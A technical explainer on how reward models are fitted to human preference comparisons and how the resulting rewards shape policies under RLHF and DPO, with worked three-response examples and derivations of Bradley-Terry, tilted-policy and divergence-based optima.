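# Optimal reward models for preference data, and how they steer policy training in RLHF and DPO

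## From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Developers use RLHF for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as tact or a helpful tone.

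RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Today it is one part of post-training, the stages that come after a model has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two other parts: instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training tasks have answers that can be checked. With verifiable rewards, a checker supplies the reward. In RLHF, the data show only which answer was preferred, so somebody has to infer a reward from them.

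### Policies and preference pairs

A language model takes a prompt, x, and produces a response, y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. In the RLHF literature, the policy is the language model, and a complete response counts as one action. This is a very simple case of reinforcement learning, because each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward.

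Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have tuned on example answers. A frozen copy of this model is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers typically use it to sample two responses to the same prompt, then show both to an annotator, who labels one chosen and the other rejected. The two labeled responses form a preference pair.

Annotators could instead score each response out of ten, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that in early experiments they struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. It also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Annotators sometimes disagree on comparisons too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), trained annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of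 such data therefore has to give the probability that one response is preferred to another, since predicting only a winner would be wrong for many annotators.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds (written "log" or "ln" here). A probability of 2/3 has odds of 2 and log-odds of ln 2, about 0.693, while a probability of 1/2 has log-odds of 0. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

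The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a fixed positive strength w, and that responses win in proportion to their strengths:

P(a beats b) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b))

Setting the reward r equal to log w and dividing top and bottom by w(a) gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The difference between two rewards is therefore the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. This assumption about people can fail, for instance when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

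If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, their rewards are ln 4 (about 1.386), ln 2 (about 0.693) and 0. A beats B with probability 4/6, or 2/3. A beats C with probability 4/5, and B beats C with probability 2/3. If annotators make 45 comparisons, 15 for each pair, A would on average beat B ten times and C twelve times, and B would beat C ten times. The odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 2 and B beats C at odds of 2, A beats C at odds of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any two of the three win rates therefore determine the third.

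The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C would change none of the win rates, so no number of comparisons could reveal the shift. More generally, comparisons identify the reward only up to an added constant that may differ from prompt to prompt (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Developers fix the zero point by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by their annotators scored 0 on average.

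In practice, nobody knows the strengths, and there are too many possible responses to tabulate. Developers therefore train a network to estimate the reward from the text of the prompt and response. They usually take a copy of the tuned language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a linear layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y).

The network learns by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of one observed choice is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For independent choices these probabilities multiply; taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss for training to minimise:

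loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all preference pairs

With the example's rewards, the loss is −ln(2/3), about 0.405, when A wins the comparison and −ln(1/3), about 1.099, when B wins. If the reward model scored the two responses equally, the loss would be about 0.693 either way.

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from one ranking share responses, so they are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing each ranking as one unit prevented this. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate, so there was probably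 little room to improve on that measure.

### Maximising reward under a KL penalty

The second stage trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy, π_ref. Without this constraint, the policy can move far from the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on and get high scores for text that no annotator would choose. The constraint uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

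The objective subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the average reward. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Both sums run over all responses y. The first is the average reward of the policy and the second is the KL penalty.

The best possible policy has an exact formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

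J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not add up to 1. Call its total Z, so that Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) by Z π_r(y) in the merged sum. The logarithm of Z comes out as a separate term, and what remains is a KL divergence:

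J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and is zero only when π = π_r. So the tilted policy π_r is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β log Z. Adding a constant to every r(y) does not change this policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

Suppose the reference policy in the example produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1. Then exp(r/β) is the strength of each response.

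| Response | Strength | Reward r | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r/β) | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.386 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.421 |
| B | 2 | 0.693 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| Total | | | 1 | Z = 1.9 | 1 |

C is the weakest response, but the tilted policy still gives it about a quarter of the probability because the reference policy produced it half the time. A policy that always answered with A would earn the highest average reward, 1.386, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be ln 5, about 1.609, so its objective would be −0.223. The reference policy has an objective of 0.485, and the tilted policy has an objective of ln 1.9, about 0.642.

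A smaller coefficient β lets the reward change the policy more. The probability of A rises to 0.653 at β = 0.5 but is only 0.302 at β = 2, where C remains the most likely response at 0.378.

Z is easy to compute by hand for three responses, but for a real language model the sum runs over every possible text, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. They sample responses from the current policy, score each one as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

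PPO may not reach the tilted policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap on a task with a known reward, the log-odds that a sentiment classifier gave to a text being positive. They estimated the tilted policy's reward by sampling many texts from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million texts, as in their main experiments, the PPO policy's reward was still clearly lower than this estimate at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

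### From taste tests to language models

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) traces the interest in such comparisons to taste testing, where judges tire quickly and do better with only a few samples at a time. In a small example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compare roast pork from hogs fed three different diets. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same formula for chess tournaments in 1929. Bradley also suggests that the natural measure of an item's position on a scale is the logarithm of its strength, which people working on RLHF call the reward.

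*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to deep reinforcement learning. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the program trained to maximise it. The paper compares the learned reward to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points predicts who will win. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and could teach it a new behaviour, such as a backflip, with about an hour of their time.

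Ziegler and colleagues then applied the approach to a language model with 774 million parameters, adding the KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They used the penalty to keep some variety in the output, to hold the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their story-writing tasks, to keep the text coherent, since annotators judged only style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

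Summarisation needed 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and annotators preferred these copies to summaries written by people. The team suspected that annotators were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The reward model was fitted to all the annotators' choices, including any that relied on this shortcut.

Ouyang and colleagues combined the three steps that most later accounts treat as standard. They tuned the model on example answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. About 40 contractors supplied the examples and the comparisons. Annotators preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

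A year later, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO computes a reward by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the reference policy, and uses that reward in the pairwise loss. Training on preference pairs then changes the policy directly, without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy.

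The basic formulas have hardly changed since. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues, gives the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, penalised objective and tilted policy. Their main criticism of the standard method is that it ignores uncertainty in the fitted reward.

The example started with rewards and derived comparisons from them. A developer has only the comparisons and must infer a reward from them, and it is not obvious what makes one reward better than another. The optimal reward could be the one that best predicts the outcomes of comparisons, the one that best distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, or the one that produces a good policy when training maximises it.

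## The reward that best predicts comparisons: a log-odds function

Reward models learn by minimising the pairwise loss, so one candidate for the best reward is the function with the lowest loss. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, this function's reward for one response minus its reward for another equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second.

### One pair

Suppose people prefer a to b with probability p, and write m for the reward difference r(a) − r(b). A comparison that a wins costs −log σ(m), and one that b wins costs −log σ(−m). The expected loss is

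L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log σ(−m) is −σ(m). Therefore

L′(m) = −p(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − p)σ(m) = σ(m) − p

The first derivative is zero exactly when σ(m) = p, which means m = log(p/(1 − p)). The second derivative, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is always positive, so this is the curve's only minimum.

In the running example, A beats B with probability 2/3, so the best reward difference m is ln 2. The expected loss is 0.637 there, 0.693 at m = 0, and 0.794 at m = 2, where the model overestimates how often A wins. No reward can bring the loss below 0.637, because B wins a third of the comparisons.

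### All pairs at once

The loss on a whole dataset averages these curves, one per pair, weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. A model that could pick a separate m for every pair would do best by picking each pair's log-odds. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for any function of a prompt and two responses, and note that it follows from standard results on classification.

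A reward model has less freedom, since it gives each response one number. Its differences must sum to zero around any three responses:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0

Log-odds need not obey this rule, but they do under the Bradley-Terry assumption that some reward r* satisfies p = σ(r*(a) − r*(b)) for every pair. Setting r = r* then minimizes the loss on every pair at once, so any other reward that does equally well must have the same differences as r* on every pair that annotators compare. The optimum therefore doesn't depend on whether annotators see a pair often or rarely.

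Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach the same result by another route. They show that the pairwise loss equals a constant plus a term proportional to the average KL divergence between people's true preference probabilities and the model's. That divergence is zero only when the probabilities agree. (For some datasets the optimal reward is also the logarithm of the chosen-to-rejected ratio, which is in general a different quantity.)

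We can check the example's rewards by differentiating the total loss. The derivative with respect to a response's reward is its predicted number of wins minus its actual number. In the 45 comparisons, A wins 22 times on average, B 15 times and C 8 times. With rewards ln 4, ln 2 and 0, A's predicted number of wins is 15 × 2/3 + 15 × 4/5 = 22, and the predictions for B and C are 15 and 8, so all the derivatives are zero. With equal rewards, each response would have 15 predicted wins, and training would raise A's reward and lower C's.

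The average loss at the optimum is 0.591. Doubling all three rewards raises it to 0.662, because the model then gives A an 80% chance of beating B. The doubled rewards still rank the likelier winner higher in every pair, so they are right 71% of the time, the most any predictor can achieve on this data. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas the loss also depends on the gaps between them. Wills and colleagues show that a loss close to its minimum does guarantee nearly the best possible accuracy.

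### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Comparisons depend only on reward differences, so they determine the reward only up to an added constant c(x) for each prompt x. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. They note that this ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended application.

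For ranking responses to one prompt, the constant plainly does no harm, and it cancels out of the tilted policy.

*Poolwise* (2026) notes, however, that a shift c(x) can arbitrarily change comparisons between prompts without changing the loss or the accuracy. For example, a developer who discards all training examples scoring below some threshold is relying on a zero point that the preference data did not supply. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that, without a common anchor, a low average reward on a prompt does not indicate that the prompt is hard. Fitting the reward to numerical ratings with a squared loss would remove the ambiguity, because the ratings have their own level.

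*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) compares two common conventions for choosing the constant, setting one reference item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The paper proves that the zero-sum convention gives the smallest total variance across the estimated scores. A poorly chosen reference item can add its own uncertainty to every other item's estimated score.

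A prompt to a language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so RLHF usually uses an average over some distribution instead, such as the annotators' answers that Ouyang and colleagues used. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, subtract the average reward under a "calibration policy". This can be any fixed policy, and they observe that which one is chosen does not affect the optimal policy. In the example, with the reference policy as the calibration policy, the amount to subtract is 0.2 × 1.386 + 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.485.

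| Convention | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is the reference item | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Rewards sum to zero | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Average reward under π_ref is zero | 0.901 | 0.208 | −0.485 |

All three rows give the same win rates and the same tilted policy.

The constant is harmless only if comparisons link all the responses to a prompt. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) states the ambiguity more generally, showing that the data determine the reward only up to a function that is constant within each compared pair. If annotators had compared only A with B, the reward of C could take any value without changing the loss. Setting it to 0 gives C a probability of 0.263 under the tilted policy, and setting it to ln 4 gives it 0.588. C's reward then depends on the network and how it generalises, because the labels on that prompt don't constrain it.

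Ferrara and colleagues also identify an ambiguity that more comparisons cannot resolve. If all annotators lean towards some attribute, such as length, the data look exactly as they would if the attribute made responses better. Moving an amount c of this shared bias into the reward changes no predicted judgement, but it multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response with the attribute, rather than an otherwise identical one without it, by exp(c/β). They tested the effect by adding signatures to responses and simulating annotators who favoured certain names. The policy signed with both kinds of name equally often before DPO, and afterwards it signed with the favoured kind with probability 0.96. They call the choice of how much bias to remove a normative decision, which cannot be made from the labels alone.

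### A hidden score plus noise

The random-utility model offers an interpretation of what the log-odds reward measures. Each response has a quality q(y), and an annotator perceives a score u(y) = q(y) + s·ε, where ε is random noise and s sets its size. The annotator picks the response with the higher score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each annotator is perfectly consistent, so the randomness comes from which annotator judges the pair.

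The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The proof is short. If ε is Gumbel noise, exp(−ε) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, like the waiting time for a random event. So exp(−u(y)/s) is an exponential waiting time with rate w(y) = exp(q(y)/s), and the response with the highest score is the one whose event comes first. When two such events race, the one with rate w(a) comes first with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)). The strengths in the Bradley-Terry model are therefore the rates in this race, and

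P(a beats b) = σ((q(a) − q(b))/s)

Gaussian noise gives Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces the sigmoid with the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. The two models are hard to tell apart. If A beats B 2/3 of the time and B beats C 2/3 of the time, then A beats C 80% of the time under Bradley-Terry and about 80.6% under Thurstone. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, it would take around 20,000 comparisons of A with C for that gap to reach two standard errors. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the logistic form to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

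Both models make the strong assumption that every response has the same noise scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a 2026 paper that treats Bradley-Terry as a special case, presents a model that learns a distribution of scores for each response. If some annotators love a response and others dislike it, its distribution can have two peaks, whereas an ordinary reward model would give it a single middling score.

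### Scale and the coefficient β

The random-utility formula uses quality only after dividing it by s, so preference data identify r = q/s, but never q or s separately. The example's win rates are consistent with qualities of 1.386, 0.693 and 0 and noise of size 1, or with qualities and noise ten times as large. Sun and colleagues study a related case where response qualities follow a normal distribution and annotators vary in skill. The share of correct labels depends only on the product of the annotators' skill and the spread in quality. It is 67.5% when that product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2, whether the improvement comes from better annotators or more varied responses.

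Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change their order. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for picking the best of several sampled responses. That argument does not extend to the tilted policy, which depends on the sizes of reward differences. For example, widening the gap between A and B but not the gap between B and C would keep the order but change the policy.

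A uniform change of scale is easier to handle, because the tilted policy depends on the reward only through r/β. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling the reward alone has the same effect as halving β, which raised the probability of A to 0.653 in the example. The right β therefore depends on the units of the reward, and developers have to find it by trial. Li and Yan cite values of around 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT. At β = 0.02, the tilted policy in the three-response example would almost always answer with A.

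One β can absorb one scale, but the noise may differ between prompts. Annotators may agree readily about arithmetic and disagree about poetry, in which case the fitted rewards for the two kinds of prompt have different units. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to estimate a scale for each prompt. This is difficult when a dataset has only one pair per prompt, so the method trains auxiliary policies first, fits the scale to their predictions on prompts they have not trained on, and limits it to between half and twice the average. (Even a correct scale affects how training proceeds, as well as where it ends.)

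### When the best-fitting reward is infinite

So far we have assumed that p can be estimated from the data. But real preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the loss for each pair is −log σ(m), which falls towards zero as m grows and never reaches a minimum. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this loss as treating the chosen response as certain to win, which would require an infinite reward difference. DPO has the same problem because it uses the same loss.

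The margin m diverges slowly. The derivative is σ(m) − 1, whose magnitude shrinks roughly as exp(−m), so under gradient descent m grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. If m were a free parameter with a step size of 1, it would be about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million. A reward difference of 7 already implies a 99.9% chance of winning, based on a single judgement.

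More labels help only if some of them disagree. If A won all 30 of its comparisons and B beat C in 10 out of 15, r(B) − r(C) would settle at ln 2 while r(A) grew without limit. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite solution exists exactly when, for every split of the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. Wu, Junker and Niezink restate this condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. A finite solution exists exactly when one can follow arrows from any response to any other, and it is unique once a convention fixes the additive constant.

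The condition is necessary because, if one group has never lost to the other, raising all of the first group's rewards by the same amount never increases the loss. It is sufficient because a path of arrows leads from a to b. If b's reward rises without limit above a's, then somewhere along that path a response beat another whose reward becomes far higher, and the loss on that comparison grows without limit. The loss is therefore low only in a bounded region, and a minimum must exist there. *ChoiceRank* (2016) uses this argument for a related model of choice.

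With one comparison of each pair in the example, the condition holds only if the results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The chance of a cycle in either direction is 8/45, or about 18%, and the fitted rewards are then all equal. Otherwise, at least one reward difference is infinite. With 15 comparisons per pair, the condition is much more likely to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that every pair has wins in both directions, which comes to 96% for the example.

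Preference data for language models look much more like the first case. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which it either won or lost. Rankings do not solve this, because the top response still beats all the others.

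Reward models still work because they compute rewards from the text. When similar responses win some comparisons and lose others, a network that cannot distinguish them has to give them moderate rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a network's reward differences converge to the true ones as data accumulate. Convergence is worst for lopsided pairs, where a small error in probability becomes a large error in reward. An error of 0.01 in p shifts the log-odds by about 0.04 when p is 0.5, but by about 1 when p is near 0.99.

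However, a network with enough parameters can fit every label, and then the divergence returns. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simpler setting, a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on noisy yes-or-no labels. If gradient descent runs forever, the weights and the loss on new data both grow without limit. Stopping at the right time makes the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which developers do not know. In practice, they can stop when the loss on held-out comparisons begins to rise.

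A penalty on large rewards has a similar effect. Adding (λ/2)m² to the loss for a single label, where m is the reward difference, gives a finite optimum at σ(−m) = λm. The best reward difference is about 1.63 with λ = 0.1 and about 3.36 with λ = 0.01. The label is the same in both cases, so the penalty alone determines the size of the difference. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues show that early stopping and a squared penalty on the weights produce similar paths of solutions. For every stopping time, there is a penalty whose solution is within 45 degrees of the early-stopped one and differs in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

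*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* uses ratings from annotators or AI judges of how much better the chosen response is. A slight preference can then have a target probability of, say, 0.6, for which the optimal reward difference is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

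## The ratio of chosen to rejected responses

The pairwise loss depends on which response beat which. A cruder summary of the same data sorts the responses to a prompt into two groups, chosen and rejected, and ignores who met whom. Write p+(y) for the share of the chosen group that consists of response y, and p−(y) for its share of the rejected group. The chosen-to-rejected ratio is

R(y) = p+(y) / p−(y)

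Its logarithm is another candidate for the best reward. It is positive for responses that turn up more often among winners than among losers.

In the running example's 45 comparisons, A wins 22 times and loses 8 on average, B wins 15 and loses 15, and C wins 8 and loses 22. The ratios of wins to losses are 2.75, 1 and 0.364, and their logarithms are 1.012, 0 and −1.012. The Bradley-Terry rewards, shifted to sum to zero, are 0.693, 0 and −0.693. Both rank A first and C last, but the log ratios place A and C 46% further apart.

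### Classifying single responses

Suppose a classifier receives one response at a time, drawn from either group with equal probability, and outputs the probability D(y) that it came from the chosen group. Its expected loss on response y is

−½ p+(y) log D(y) − ½ p−(y) log(1 − D(y))

Setting the derivative to zero gives D(y) = p+(y)/(p+(y) + p−(y)). The log-odds of this probability are log(p+(y)/p−(y)), so with unlimited data the classifier's score is log R(y). If the groups differ in size, every score shifts by the logarithm of the size ratio.

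The ratio R depends only on the fraction of its comparisons that a response wins. If a response appears in n comparisons and wins a fraction W of them, it appears nW times in the chosen group and n(1 − W) times in the rejected group. Every comparison adds one response to each group, so the groups are the same size and R = W/(1 − W). The reward log R is therefore the log-odds of the response's average win rate, which is closely related to the Borda count in voting theory. A wins 22 of its 30 comparisons, or 73.3%, and the log-odds of 73.3% are 1.012. This argument assumes nothing about people's preferences, so it holds even if they are cyclic.

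Unlike the pairwise loss, the classifier fixes the additive constant, but the zero point is not very informative. A score of 0 means that the response wins half its comparisons with other responses to the same prompt, so a terrible response can score 0 if the others are equally bad.

### The pairwise loss on shuffled pairs

The pairwise loss can also lead to log R. Suppose we draw a chosen response from p+ and, independently, a rejected response from p−, and treat them as a preference pair. Responses a and b then meet with a as the winner with probability p+(a)p−(b), and with b as the winner with probability p+(b)p−(a). The odds that a wins are

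p+(a)p−(b) / (p+(b)p−(a)) = R(a)/R(b)

Shuffled pairs always fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with strengths R(y), even if the original comparisons did not. The pairwise loss is lowest when reward differences equal the log-odds of winning, so the optimal reward for these pairs is log R(y) plus a constant.

| Pair | First response wins, real pairs | First response wins, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
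| A and B | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A and C | 80.0% | 88.3% |
| B and C | 66.7% | 73.3% |

(In the example, 28% of shuffled pairs contain the same response twice. Their loss is ln 2 whatever the reward.)

The chosen and rejected responses in a real pair are not independent draws, because the rejected response is the one that lost to the chosen response in an annotator's comparison. Shuffling the pairs, so that each chosen response is matched with a random rejected one, keeps every response and label. But it changes the optimal reward under the same loss from the Bradley-Terry reward to the log ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities. With β = 1, the tilted policy changes from (0.421, 0.316, 0.263) to (0.533, 0.291, 0.176).

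Developers have no reason to shuffle their pairs, but training methods that use only single responses labelled good or bad have the same effect. They discard the pairing even when the data come from ordinary comparisons.

### How the opponents affect the ratio

Unlike the Bradley-Terry reward, the ratio depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If annotators compared A with B 30 times instead of 15, A would win 32 of 45 comparisons and B would win 20 of 45. The log ratios would become 0.901, −0.223 and −1.012, even though the annotators' preferences had not changed. If they compared B mostly with a very weak fourth response, B's average win rate could exceed A's, and the ratio would then wrongly rank B above A.

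In the example, A is also never compared with itself. A language model has so many possible responses that two samples rarely coincide, so every response is compared with effectively the same pool. To imitate this with three responses, suppose both members of each pair come from the reference policy, and annotators pick at random when the two are identical. The average win rates are then 0.70, 0.55 and 0.39. Their log-odds are 0.847, 0.201 and −0.447, so the gaps between adjacent values are about 0.65, a little smaller than the true 0.693. The tilted policy is (0.405, 0.318, 0.277), close to the Bradley-Terry answer.

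With a common pool, the ratio can only shrink the gaps. Let F be a response's average win rate, which is the average of σ(r − r′) over opponents with reward r′. When r rises by a small amount, the log-odds of F rise by that amount times

average of σ(1 − σ) / (F(1 − F))

This factor is at most 1, because the average of σ² is at least F². The shrinkage can be severe when rewards in the pool vary widely. If half the opponents have a reward of 3 and half have −3, raising a response's reward from 0 to 1 raises its log ratio by only 0.20, because the response still usually loses to the strong opponents and beats the weak ones.

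### How the loss determines the reward

The log ratio is one of several rewards that training on the two groups can produce. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) study three methods that use single labelled responses: Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the binary classifier optimiser (BCO) and their own KL-divergence optimiser (KLDO). Each method computes its reward from the policy itself, as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). They show that the lowest value of each loss depends on a divergence, which measures how different the chosen and rejected distributions are.

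For KTO, the loss is the average of 1 − σ(r − z) over chosen responses plus the average of σ(r − z) over rejected ones, where z is an offset. This equals

1 − Σ (p+(y) − p−(y)) σ(r(y) − z)

The best σ is 1 wherever p+ exceeds p− and 0 wherever p+ is smaller, so the optimal reward is plus or minus infinity. A response that wins 51% of its comparisons gets the same reward as one that wins 99%. The lowest possible loss is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p+ and p−. That distance is 0.311 in the example.

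BCO trains an ordinary classifier, so its optimum is log R plus an offset. The proof assumes the offset can take any value, but BCO sets it halfway between the average rewards of the two groups. The formula is then exact only if KL(p+ ‖ p−) equals KL(p− ‖ p+), as in the symmetrical example.

KLDO minimises the logarithm of the average of exp(r) over rejected responses, minus the average reward of chosen responses. The derivative is zero when p+(y) is proportional to p−(y) exp(r(y)), so r is again log R plus a constant. The lowest loss is −KL(p+ ‖ p−), or −0.315 in the example. For both BCO and KLDO, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) R(y)^(1/β).

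The same method works for a large family of divergences. A convex function f defines the divergence, and an increasing function g, the link, maps the reward to the range the loss requires. The optimal reward is g⁻¹(f′(R)). Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, list six divergences with their links. With β = 1 and constants dropped, they give the following rewards and policies for the running example.

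| Divergence | Optimal reward | Rewards of A, B, C | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (KLDO), reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon (BCO) | log R | 1.012, 0, −1.012 | 0.533, 0.291, 0.176 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ log R | 0.506, 0, −0.506 | 0.355, 0.321, 0.323 |
| Pearson χ² | 2(R − 1) | 3.5, 0, −1.273 | 0.938, 0.042, 0.020 |
| Total variation (KTO) | all or nothing | ∞, 0, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 |

All four rows rank the responses in the same order, but the probability of A ranges from 0.355 to 1. A policy cannot match the last row exactly. A starts with a probability of 0.2, which can rise to at most 1, so the reward that the policy assigns to A alone cannot exceed β ln 5.

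Haldar and colleagues found no closed form for DPO. They proved only that a multiple of the total variation distance limits how low its loss can go, and they conjectured that its optimal policy also favours responses with a higher ratio. The shuffling argument shows that for independent draws DPO's optimum is log R, the same as for BCO and KLDO. They also state that their results do not depend on how the two responses in a pair are linked. That holds for the three losses that use single responses, but DPO's optimum can be either log R or the Bradley-Terry reward, depending on the link.

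The experiments covered five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark still succeeded after training. For Mistral 7B, the success rate was 87.7% after DPO, 40.4% after KTO, 3.1% after BCO and 1.9% after KLDO. BCO did better than DPO on all five models, and KLDO did better than DPO on four. On the exception, Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 10.8% after KLDO and 6.2% after DPO. The proposed explanation for DPO's weaker results is that its objective flattens out early as the two groups move apart.

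These data cannot show which form of reward is better. The rejected response to every harmless prompt was the same refusal sentence, and that sentence was the chosen response to every harmful prompt. A response that is only chosen or only rejected for a given prompt has a log ratio of plus or minus infinity, so BCO and KLDO have the same all-or-nothing optimum here as KTO. The large differences between the three methods must come from how training approaches that optimum.

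### Contrastive learning and mutual information

Contrastive learning trains a scoring function to pick out a genuine example from decoys. The pairwise loss does this with one decoy, the rejected response. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives this connection by assuming that chosen responses come from one reweighted version of the reference policy and rejected responses from another.

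They start from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan for the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = max over T of { average of T under P − log(average of exp(T) under Q) }

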